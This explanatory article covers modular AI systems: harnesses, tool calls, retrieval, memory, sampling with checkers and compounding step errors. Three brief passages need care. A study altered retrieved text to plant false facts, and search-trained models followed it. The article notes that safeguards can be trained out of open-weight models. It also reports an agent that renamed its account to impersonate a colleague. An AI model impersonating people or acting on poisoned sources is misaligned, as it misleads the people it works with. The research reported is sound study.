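# Modular AI systems: tools and memory around a core model, the concentration of capability, and safety

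## What a modular AI system is

A modular AI system combines a trained language model with other software, such as a search engine, a program that runs code or a store of saved notes, to complete tasks. The language model is called the core model, and everything else is the surrounding system. ChatGPT is a familiar example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

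Either the core model or the components around it could do much of the work in a modular system. For example, the model can recall a population figure, or a search engine can look it up. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several years of design and describes work moving out of the model's weights, first into its context and then into a layer of software that engineers call the harness.

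### Weights and context

A core model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. In the first stage of training, the network makes predictions about a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

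Facts, skills and habits of style are mixed together in a trained model's weights with no index, so they are hard to correct. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a country's head of state. To change that one fact inside the weights, a developer has to retrain the model, edit the weights directly or patch its behaviour with more training, and each of these can disrupt other things the model has learned.

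In use, the model takes in text and produces text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number), and the model produces new tokens one at a time. The text available to the model when it produces its next output is called its context. Every model has a maximum context length, called the context window, and both the tokens it receives and the tokens it produces count towards this limit.

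The core model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Let's build a tool-using agent*, an Educated Guesswork blog post that builds a small assistant from scratch, demonstrates this with a bare chatbot. The user writes "My shirt is blue" and asks in the next message what colour the shirt is, and the chatbot replies that it cannot see what anyone is wearing. To fix this, other software stores the conversation and resends all of it with every new message, so the chatbot appears to remember what was said.

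### What the surrounding system adds

A tool is a program that the core model can call. Since the model only produces text, it cannot run anything itself, and the surrounding software has to do the running. The sequence in Educated Guesswork is typical:

1. The software places a description of each tool in the context: its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs.
2. The model outputs a request in a set format, with the name of a tool and values for the inputs.
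3. The software detects the request and runs the tool.
4. The software adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

The model receives only a tool's description and its result. The post's thermometer tool is a dummy that always returns 25, so the model reports 25°C. In one run the user had not named a room, and the model filled in "living room" without asking. Developers train models to use tools in general rather than these specific ones, so a builder can add an ability by writing an ordinary program and describing it in a sentence or two.

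External memory consists of notes, files or databases that are stored outside the model's weights and persist between tasks. It is often implemented as two tools, one to write and one to read back. Retrieval means finding relevant text in an outside store and placing it in the model's context.

A workflow is a fixed or planned sequence of model calls, tool calls and checks. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice every builder faces between writing the control logic in ordinary code, which calls the model at set points, and letting the model choose the next step. Google's AlphaCode 2, which solves programming-contest problems, takes the first approach. Its models generate up to a million candidate programs for one problem, and the system then filters and scores them. ChatGPT Plus in 2024 left more to the model, which chose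 when to open the web browser or run code. People usually call a system an agent when the model chooses the next step.

The harness is the software that runs the core model in a loop, gives it tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, a statement of what the agent may do, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output and sends the longer text back, repeating this until the model produces an ordinary message for the user. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter stand-in once it passes a certain length.

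Harnesses also limit and record what agents do. Zhou and colleagues find much the same features in separately developed products: caps on steps and cost, a sandbox (a closed-off workspace that limits which files and networks the agent can reach), points at which a person has to approve an action, and logs of everything that happened. The vocabulary is still unsettled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the loop and "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions, whereas Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. Anthropic's more important point is that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together.

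### One question, with and without the parts

Suppose a woman asks an assistant what her monthly mortgage payment would be at this week's average interest rate. She mentioned last week that she wants to borrow $240,000 over 25 years. (The figures are invented.)

The core model alone receives only today's question. Last week's conversation is not in its context, so she has to give the size and length of the loan again. Even then, the model lacks this week's rate because its weights stopped changing when training ended, and it may use an older rate, such as 3.9%. It then has to produce the payment as a string of digits, without a calculator. If the arithmetic is correct, the answer at 3.9% is about $1,254 a month, which looks reasonable but is $163 less than the payment at the real rate of 5.1%.

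The same core model, with the same weights, can also run inside a harness with a notes folder, a search engine and a code interpreter (a program that runs code and returns the output).

1. The harness sends the model the question, its instructions and descriptions of the three tools. The model outputs a request to read the saved notes on the mortgage. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the context: $240,000, 25 years.
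2. The model outputs a search query. The search engine returns a page from this week that gives the average rate as 5.1%.
3. The model writes a few lines of code for the standard formula, payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where P is the 240,000 borrowed, r is the monthly rate of 0.051/12, and n is the 300 monthly payments. The code interpreter runs the lines and returns 1417.03.
4. The model outputs a request to save the rate and its date, and the harness writes them to the notes.
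5. The model outputs a reply of about $1,417 a month, with the source of the rate. This contains no tool call, so the harness shows it to the user and stops.

| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Core model | The whole context so far | A tool request or a final answer |
| Notes | A request to read, or text to save | The saved text, or a confirmation |
| Search engine | A query | Pages or passages |
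| Code interpreter | A short program | The program's output |
| Harness | The user's question, then each output from the model and the tools | The next context for the model, and finally the answer for the user |

The core model still had to work out which facts were missing, pick the right rate from a page that probably listed several, and choose a suitable formula. If it picks the wrong rate, or the page is wrong, the interpreter will compute a precise but wrong payment. Weak models also fail to use the tools they have. In Educated Guesswork's trials, a small model with a working tool for turning on the heating replied that it could not control physical devices, unless the user explicitly told it to use the tool. The outside parts handled memory, lookup and arithmetic, but left judgement to the core model. Some researchers now propose a small core that does little except reason and look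 things up.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

The term "compound AI system" comes from an essay that Zaharia and colleagues first published on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group. They define it as a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as repeated calls to a model, retrievers or external tools. An AI model, by contrast, is a statistical model, such as a network that predicts the next token. The mortgage assistant is a compound system by this definition. But the definition gives little help in classifying a network that has several distinct parts, as most large models do.

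Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draw the line more sharply. On their definition a compound AI system is a set of distinct components, at least one of them an AI model, which takes inputs of a specified form and produces outputs of a specified form to complete a task. They add two conditions:

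- Each component takes inputs, or produces outputs, of a different form from those of the system as a whole.
- Whatever happens to the data outside the models, such as combining or reformatting it, is not something that the training routine learned.

The second condition, on training, seems to determine most of what counts as a compound system. Read strictly, the first would exclude a system that asks one model the same question many times and returns the most common answer, since each call has the same form of input and output as the whole system. Yet Schiestle and Imbrie do count such systems. The training condition is also broad. A template that rewrites a user's question before the model receives it is a second component, so even simple prompt engineering makes a compound system.

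Schiestle and Imbrie's test case is the mixture-of-experts model, which has several sub-networks (the experts) and a gate that selects which of them handle a given input. After OpenAI released GPT-4, observers argued over whether it was one model or a system of eight. Schiestle and Imbrie classify such designs by how the parts are trained and connected, not by the number of experts. If the developer trains the gate and the experts together, an input makes a single pass through one network, of which perhaps an eighth is active, and they count the whole thing as a model. If the developer trains eight models separately and a gate outside them chooses among their outputs, they count it as a compound system. GPT-4 could therefore have contained experts, as rumoured, and still have been the single model that OpenAI said it was.

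This test is workable but hard for outsiders to apply, because text goes in and text comes out either way, and only the developer knows the training history for certain. The boundary also shifts over time, because developers often train into a later model what an earlier system did with separate parts. The test does not depend on who owns the parts. Eight separately trained experts in one company's data centre form a compound system, even though that company controls all of it.

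### Open-weight and closed models

Ownership depends heavily on who has the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a partner's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a finer scale, which runs from closed to open. The closed levels are models that only the developer can use, models inside a single app, models that other software can call over the internet, and models that customers can also fine-tune (train further on their own data) through the developer's service. The more open levels are models with downloadable weights, followed by releases that also include the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. Many open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without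 the training code.

A builder can attach search, tools, notes and a harness to a closed or an open-weight model. With a closed model, the builder rents the core, and the developer can monitor use, filter requests, fix faults for everyone at once, and change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the builder can run the core on private machines, which keeps sensitive records on site, and can fine-tune it freely, such as for a minority language or for drafting legal documents. But users can also train its safeguards away. Once copies are released, nobody can recall them, and the developer cannot make users install a fix.

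Closed models have generally been more capable than open-weight ones, but the gap is now short. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK government's AI safety institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

A bank could assemble the mortgage assistant from a rented core model, another company's search engine, a free harness and its own customer notes, and it would depend on each supplier for a different part of what the assistant can do. When work moves out of the weights, then, knowing who has the weights is not enough to tell who holds the capability. Whether the added parts make a core model safer or more dangerous depends on what each part can do and who is in a position to restrain it. The harness can keep logs and require approval before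 an action, which a bare model cannot do, but the assistant now reads pages that strangers wrote and can change files. Its protections may also be incomplete. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

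## How search and memory supply knowledge the core model lacks

The mortgage assistant needed a search engine because this week's interest rate was not in its weights. Training a larger model for longer can put more facts into the weights, but every fact takes up some of the model's capacity. Developers therefore keep much of a system's knowledge outside the core model, where it takes fewer resources to store and is easier to correct.

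### The cost of keeping facts in the weights

Almost all current core models are transformers, networks whose layers each have two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises research that treats the feed-forward parts as memories. Some of their units respond to a pattern in the input, such as a mention of France's capital, and their outgoing connections make a matching word, "Paris", more likely in the output. Researchers have located and edited individual facts in these feed-forward parts.

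Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much such a memory holds by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, so a model could only memorise them. The data set allowed 67,200 possible birth dates, for example, and picking out one of them takes about 16 bits (yes-or-no choices). All five attributes together take about 47 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li worked out how many bits each trained model had stored and divided by its number of parameters, which is another word for weights. Models of many sizes and shapes came out at about 2 bits per parameter. For a model with one billion parameters, that gives:

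- 1,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bits = 2,000,000,000 bits
- 2,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8 = 250,000,000 bytes, or 250 megabytes

This is enough for about 40 million of the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model seven times larger could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Ordinary training stores much less knowledge in the weights. The models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times. After seeing each fact 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter, or 125 megabytes in the example. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training data, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a label such as "wikipedia.org" in front of the useful text cut the loss to a factor of two.

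Later estimates range from about 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, mainly because they measure different things. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got 3.6 by measuring how far a model could compress random strings it had trained on, which is easier than answering questions about them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, by Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), comes closest to repeating the original experiment. They searched for the smallest network that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly and, counting all parameters, found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for sets of 1,560 facts or more. Their headline result, that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the network, doesn't contradict the 2-bit rule because it leaves out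 the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every name and relation and made up 99% of the parameters in the largest test. Their largest set had only 49,920 facts, so two bits is still a rule of thumb for models of commercial size.

Li tested 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions ranging from well known to very obscure. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li argues that better training can compress a skill, whereas a fact such as the founding year of a university cannot be worked out from anything else. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes 9 bits, however good the training is.

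### Finding a passage and placing it in the context

Retrieval avoids this problem by leaving facts in ordinary documents until someone needs them. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant how much notice she has to give before parental leave, and the answer is somewhere in a 300-page staff handbook. A basic retrieval system works in five steps and completes the first two before anyone asks a question.

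1. **Splitting.** Software cuts the handbook into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, often with some overlap. Long passages mix several subjects, while short ones can lose the heading that says which staff a rule covers.
2. **Turning text into vectors.** A separate neural network, the embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions.
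3. **Scoring.** The same network converts the nurse's question into a vector, and the software compares it with every passage. A common measure is cosine similarity, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), where q is the question's vector and p the passage's. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. **Choosing.** The software keeps the few passages with the highest scores. Some systems then run a slower model that reads the question and each passage together and puts them in a better order.
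5. **Inserting.** The software pastes the chosen passages into the core model's context, next to the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the scoring. If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for the passage on parental leave is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A passage on parking at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. The dangerous passage is the one on how much notice to give when resigning, which is at (1, 0) and scores 0.8. If the parental leave rule is missing from the handbook, the system will insert the resignation rule, and the core model has to detect that this rule answers a different question.

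*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes vector comparison as the long-standing basis of retrieval. BM25, an older alternative, scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, which suits names and part numbers. Results can depend heavily on the search engine and the collection it searches. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) tested one small model on eight sets of factual questions. The model averaged 19.8% with BM25 over Wikipedia and educational web pages, and 27.7% with a commercial web search service. Whoever runs the index therefore has some control over what the system can answer.

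### Searching over several rounds

A single search fails when the question does not contain the words that would find the answer. *T-Search* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty in recent search benchmarks. If the nurse asks where the architect of the hospital's oldest wing studied, the useful search term is the architect's name, which she does not know. The system has to find the wing, then the architect, and then the university.

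*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes one-shot retrieval, as in the handbook example, from iterative retrieval, in which each search can depend on what earlier ones found. In iterative retrieval, the core model writes the queries itself. It can reject a page that looked promising, or criticise its own draft and search again to fill a gap.

*AgenticRAG* (2026) found that a single search ranked the right document first 8.4% of the time on average. When a model could search repeatedly and open documents, it did so 43.5% of the time with GPT-5-mini and 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this gain probably came from reading the documents before ranking them, not from better queries. Letting the model send up to five queries at once, instead of one, reduced the average number of tool calls per question from 6.8 to 4.8 without changing the accuracy much.

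Every extra round of searching requires another model call and adds text to the context, but a cheaper specialist model can do the searching. *T-Search*'s open-weight retriever has 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for any one token, and it outperformed larger open models on average over seven benchmarks. A builder could connect such a retriever to a different core model that writes the final answer.

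### Notes that persist between tasks

External memory works in much the same way, but the system writes the documents itself. The core model may call a "save" tool while it works, as the mortgage assistant did. Or, once the conversation ends, the harness can prompt a model to list anything worth keeping.

Many systems summarise notes as they accumulate, which can lose details. Suppose the woman with the mortgage question first asks about $240,000 over 25 years and later decides on 20 years. A summary that reads "wants a 20-year mortgage" is correct but omits the amount. At the start of the next task, the harness loads the whole file if it is short, and otherwise retrieves the notes that best match the new request.

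Old notes become a problem when the world changes and nobody tells the assistant to update them. If the woman mentions that she is moving in with her sister for good, she has probably dropped her mortgage plans without saying so. The note about the loan is still in the store and still matches any question about housing costs, because similarity scores don't depend on a note's age. Saving a date with each entry helps with interest rates, but not with a change of plan like this.

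*STALE* (2026) uses 1,200 questions to test assistants on 400 conflicts of this kind. Models that recognised a memory as out of date did not reliably act on the new information. They also tended to go along with questions that assumed the old facts, such as "What will my mortgage payment be next year?" They had particular trouble when one new fact invalidated several notes. A prototype that checked for conflicts when it saved new information, rather than when someone asked a question, did substantially better.

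### Lookup tables built into the network

Some recent models have a memory that is partway between the weights and an outside store. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that adds very large tables of learned numbers to a transformer. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens, such as the pieces of a person's name, into row numbers. The network fetches those rows and multiplies them by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the rows fit the context so far. It then adds the result to its own calculation.

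Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model using Engram with a conventional model of the same size that used the same amount of computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a reasoning test. They attribute the reasoning gain to the early layers no longer having to piece together familiar names and phrases, which leaves more of the network free for harder work. Engram's tables could not replace the rest of the network, and results were best when the tables held 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token.

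The tables can also sit in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on expensive AI chips. The row numbers depend only on the input text, so the software can fetch rows in advance. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%.

*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much knowledge such tables can hold. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash they take up 203 gigabytes, or 40% of the model's files. When Chen and colleagues set the tables to zero, accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, fell 36.8 points from about 52%. The model still produced well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts.

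Unlike a search index, Engram's tables contain no text that a person could read, cite or correct. Training fills them along with the rest of the network, so a wrong fact in a table is about as hard to fix as one in the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model with Engram also gets the tables.

### Karpathy's "cognitive core"

The core model might need very few facts of its own if outside stores can supply them. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, proposed this in June 2025 under the name "cognitive core", according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025). He imagined a model with a few billion parameters that trades encyclopedic knowledge for ability and runs all the time on every personal computer. Karpathy's aim was a model that thinks better, whereas some developers already filter dangerous subjects out of training data for safety.

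He explained his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his view, the first stage of training both fills the model with knowledge and builds general methods for solving problems. He thinks the knowledge gets in the way of the methods. When he wrote his own code to coordinate eight AI chips, for example, coding models kept trying to put back the standard component that he had deliberately left out. He argued that people's poor memory forces them to look for patterns.

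Karpathy also called what a model retains from training a "hazy recollection", whereas text in the context is more like working memory. Patel roughly calculated that one version of Meta's Llama 3 has room in its weights for about 0.07 bits per token of training text, but uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. This compares storage space, not how much the model can use, but it helps explain why a model answers better about a chapter in its context than about one it saw in training.

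Karpathy guessed that in perhaps 20 years, a very good core could have about a billion parameters. It would probably learn from a larger model's outputs, a method called distillation. When Patel suggested that the core could be even smaller, Karpathy replied that it should keep some basic knowledge, because a model that has to look up everything cannot work through a problem internally.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, likes the idea but doubts that reasoning can be separated from knowledge so easily. People learn methods from concrete examples, and a model without those examples might lose the methods too. Good reasoning may also need broad concepts that do not fit in a small network. He cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a larger one also had patterns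 for "animal" and "pet". Even if a small core works well, people may keep choosing larger models as long as those are better.

Engram gives Karpathy some support, since moving simple lookups out of the main network improved reasoning as well as recall. Li's results also suggest that facts and skills use up parameters in different ways. But the direct test would be to remove most of a strong model's knowledge and check whether it could still reason, which neither study did.

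### Small models with search against larger models without it

Ponkshe and colleagues instead trained small models to search from the start. They inserted search queries and results into ordinary training text. The models learned to write the queries and continue the original text, but not to reproduce the search results. The table compares two of these models with two open-weight models of about 3 billion parameters that had no search. It gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions that mostly ask for a single fact and four that require combining several facts.

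| Model | Search | Single facts | Several facts | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-trained, 400 million parameters | No | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Search-trained, 400 million parameters | Yes | 37 | 13 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 29 | 17 | 23 |
| SmolLM3-3B | No | 32 | 15 | 24 |
| Search-trained, 3.3 billion parameters | Yes | 48 | 16 | 32 |

With search, the smallest model slightly outperformed both larger ones overall, though it was trained with about 6,700 times less computation than SmolLM3-3B. Its advantage came entirely from questions about single facts, and it did worse than both on every question set that required combining several facts. Even the 3.3-billion-parameter model with search was no better on those sets than Qwen2.5-3B without it.

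Model size still mattered when every model could search. After further training on conversations that included searches, the 400-million-parameter model averaged 26% and the 3.3-billion-parameter model averaged 39%. So search made up for missing facts much better than for a small network. None of these models is close to the strongest available, and the kind of model Karpathy describes, distilled from a very capable one, might combine facts better.

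Search-trained models were also easier to mislead than conventionally trained ones. When Ponkshe and colleagues altered the retrieved text to contain false facts, such as an 1889 birth year for Albert Einstein (he was born in 1879), the search-trained models moved further towards the false answer. Relying on retrieved text is useful when it is right and the weights are out of date, but a model with little knowledge of its own has less to check a source against. This creates a safety problem, which is discussed later.

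### Guessing instead of searching

A small core also has to recognise when it needs to search. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave search to Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest models had the least knowledge, yet they searched less often than the large ones and made up more answers. Some also formatted search requests incorrectly.

A small model trained to copy a larger one can learn to skip searches it needs. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on successful searches by a 32-billion-parameter model, which sometimes skipped a search because it already had the fact. The small model learned to skip searches too, even when it lacked the facts. When the researchers kept only examples in which the large model had looked everything up, the small model's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that link two Wikipedia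 articles, rose from 47.9 to 57.6. The large model scored 60.3. These scores measure how closely an answer matches the correct one. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires much harder searches, the small model scored 10 and the large one 21.

The small model struggled mostly with finding the evidence. Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that the large model had answered correctly and gave the small model the passages the large one had found. The small model then answered 74.7% correctly. It still got about a quarter wrong, even though these questions favoured it, because the passages had already been good enough for the large model.

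They also tested whether models could safely skip searches when they were confident. When the 32-billion-parameter model answered without searching on the 5% of queries where it was most confident, its score fell by 0.3 points. The scores of two trained versions of the small model fell by 4.8 and 9.0 points in the same test. A small core therefore needs to search even when its confidence is high, which makes it slower and more dependent on the search engine.

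Large models guess too. Li recalls asking GPT-4o in May 2024 about a hacking contest at his university. The model recognized the contest but made up the names of the challenges. How often a model guesses depends partly on how its developer trained it to handle doubt, so a guessing rate differs from a knowledge score. One way to calculate the guessing rate is to take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and find the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

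*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factual tests, marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Anthropic's Claude models seemed to favor accuracy on the questions they answered over answering as many as possible. Tests that count only correct answers reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. Li's test works this way, and he warns that refusals can make a cautious model's score understate its knowledge by tens of percentage points. In the FACTS search test, the top scorer at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, searched less on average than other leading models, so more searching does not always mean better answers.

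Builders can also have the software start a search automatically instead of leaving that decision to the core model. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this by having the software insert the marker that starts a search at the beginning of every answer. The model then can't skip the first search, but it still has to write a good query and decide whether the results answer the question.

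## How tools and workflows take over steps of reasoning

The surrounding system can look up facts and do calculations for the core model. In the mortgage example, the core model only had to write the right formula for the code interpreter to run, and the same few lines would work for ten thousand loans. Other parts of a system can test the model's answers, run the model many times, or split a long job into short ones.

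### Specialised programs and models

Some tools do nearly all of the reasoning on a narrow subject. A language model that plays chess poorly can send the position to Stockfish, a free program that beats every human player, and relay the move it returns. The language model contributes nothing to the choice of move, but it has to describe the board correctly.

AlphaGeometry, a Google system that Zaharia and colleagues describe, divides the work more evenly between a language model and a symbolic engine. The model suggests an addition to a geometry problem, such as an extra point or line, and the engine uses fixed rules to work out what follows. If that doesn't produce a proof, the model suggests another addition. The system performed between the silver and gold medal standards of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

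The tool can also be another language model. In the workflow of *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), the main agent runs on a strong model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and hands simple jobs such as fetching a manual page to the cheaper Haiku. Zaharia and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, a system that learns which of several models to use for each question and can match the best model's quality at up to 90% lower cost. Specialised scientific models can also be tools, including the biological models discussed in a later section.

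### Choosing and using the right tool

Tools help only if the core model recognises that it needs one and uses the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. In 750 of the tasks, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that contradicted what the model had probably memorised. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result faithfully 86% of the time. Skipping the tool was the most common failure for almost every model, at rates from 12% to 29%. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which more often called the tool and then ignored the result.

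The other 250 tasks needed no tool. Llama-3.1-70B called one anyway in 78% of them, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B never did. Training seems to matter more than size here. Soni did not test the strongest current models, which may well do better.

Instructions are a crude way to correct a model's tool use. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's tool-use errors were mostly unnecessary calls in arithmetic, but mostly missed calls on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Telling the model to use tools less would help with the first problem and worsen the second. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompts that discouraged tool use also reduced the calls that models needed. For one small model, each call saved on a hard task reduced accuracy by about 2.5 times as much as one saved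 on an easy task.

### Many attempts and a checker

A system can also run the core model several times on the same problem. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of writing a correct program, and the system has the model write ten.

- The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.8^10 = 0.11.
- The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Researchers call this coverage. If each attempt at a program has a 20% chance of being correct, ten attempts give 89% coverage. But the user wants one program, and if the system picks one of the ten at random, the chance that it is correct is still 20%. The chance rises to 89% only if something can reliably identify a correct program among the ten.

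*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) lists the few areas where answers can be checked automatically: code with a test suite, a formal proof with a proof assistant (software that verifies every step), and a numerical answer with an answer key. Tests are the weakest of these checks, because a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. A proof assistant will not accept a faulty proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. There is no quick and easy way to check a legal opinion or a business plan.

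An imperfect checker limits how much extra attempts can help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that picks at random among the answers its checker accepts:

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that the checker accepts it, right or wrong. Suppose the checker in the example accepts every correct program and one in ten wrong ones. Then a is 0.20 and s is 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28. Ten attempts give a 69% chance of success instead of 89%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 0.20/0.28, or 71%.

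Without a checker, a system can return the most common answer from several attempts. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, Bay and Yearick point out, extra attempts only make that answer more likely to be chosen. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Iyengar reports that voting over answers from Llama-3-8B stalled near 43%, though at least one attempt was correct on 98% of the problems. Asking other models to judge the answers has a similar weakness. In a related test, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight model judges.

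The coverage formula also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, some problems are much harder than others. If a model solves half of its problems 40% of the time and the other half never, its average is still 20%, but ten attempts at each will solve only about half of them. Iyengar found this pattern in Llama-3-8B, which solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. The formula predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts, but the success rates measured for each problem gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model tended to fail on the same problems, which limited how much adding it helped.

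### How errors grow in a chain

Although extra attempts give a system more chances to find a correct answer, each extra step in a task is another place it can make an error. If a task has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95^20, or 36%. If a check after each step catches and repairs four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of completing the task rises to 0.99^20, or 82%.

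| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls to about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that an improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single questions but makes the feasible task ten times longer.

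This arithmetic assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors occur independently, and that any unrepaired error ruins the task. It also assumes that the check is equally likely to catch any error and never damages a correct step. Correlated errors can raise the success rate. If every step is wrong in one run out of 20 and every step is right in the other 19, the steps are 95% reliable on average and 95% of runs succeed.

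A checker catches fewer errors when its failures are correlated with the worker's. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this by multiplying the checker's catch rate by (1 − ρ), where ρ measures how far its failures depend on the worker's. With ρ at 0.5, a checker that would otherwise catch 80% of errors catches only 40%. The error rate per step is then 3%, and the 20-step task succeeds 54% of the time instead of 82%. Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context may share fewer of the worker's mistakes, but they have not tested this.

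Agents often miss errors that they have the evidence to catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the evidence. The sample leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents repair their mistakes. But it suggests that some systems could improve without new information if a separate check compared their conclusions with what they had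 already read.

### Dividing the work among model calls

The error rate per step also tends to rise as the context fills up. Anchan and Sen measured this by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, keep a running balance through a list of transactions, some of which referred back to earlier ones. The model got 2.7% of steps wrong when the context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was above 36,000.

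They then had the model start a new conversation after every five transactions, with a short note written at the end of the previous one. The note contained the balance and any details that later transactions might need. The table gives the percentage of lists that ended with the right balance.

| Transactions | One long conversation | Fresh conversation every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
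| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

Dividing the work helps when it prevents more errors than the notes cause by omitting information. It clearly helped here, but a 10% success rate is still poor, and ordinary accounting software would do the job perfectly.

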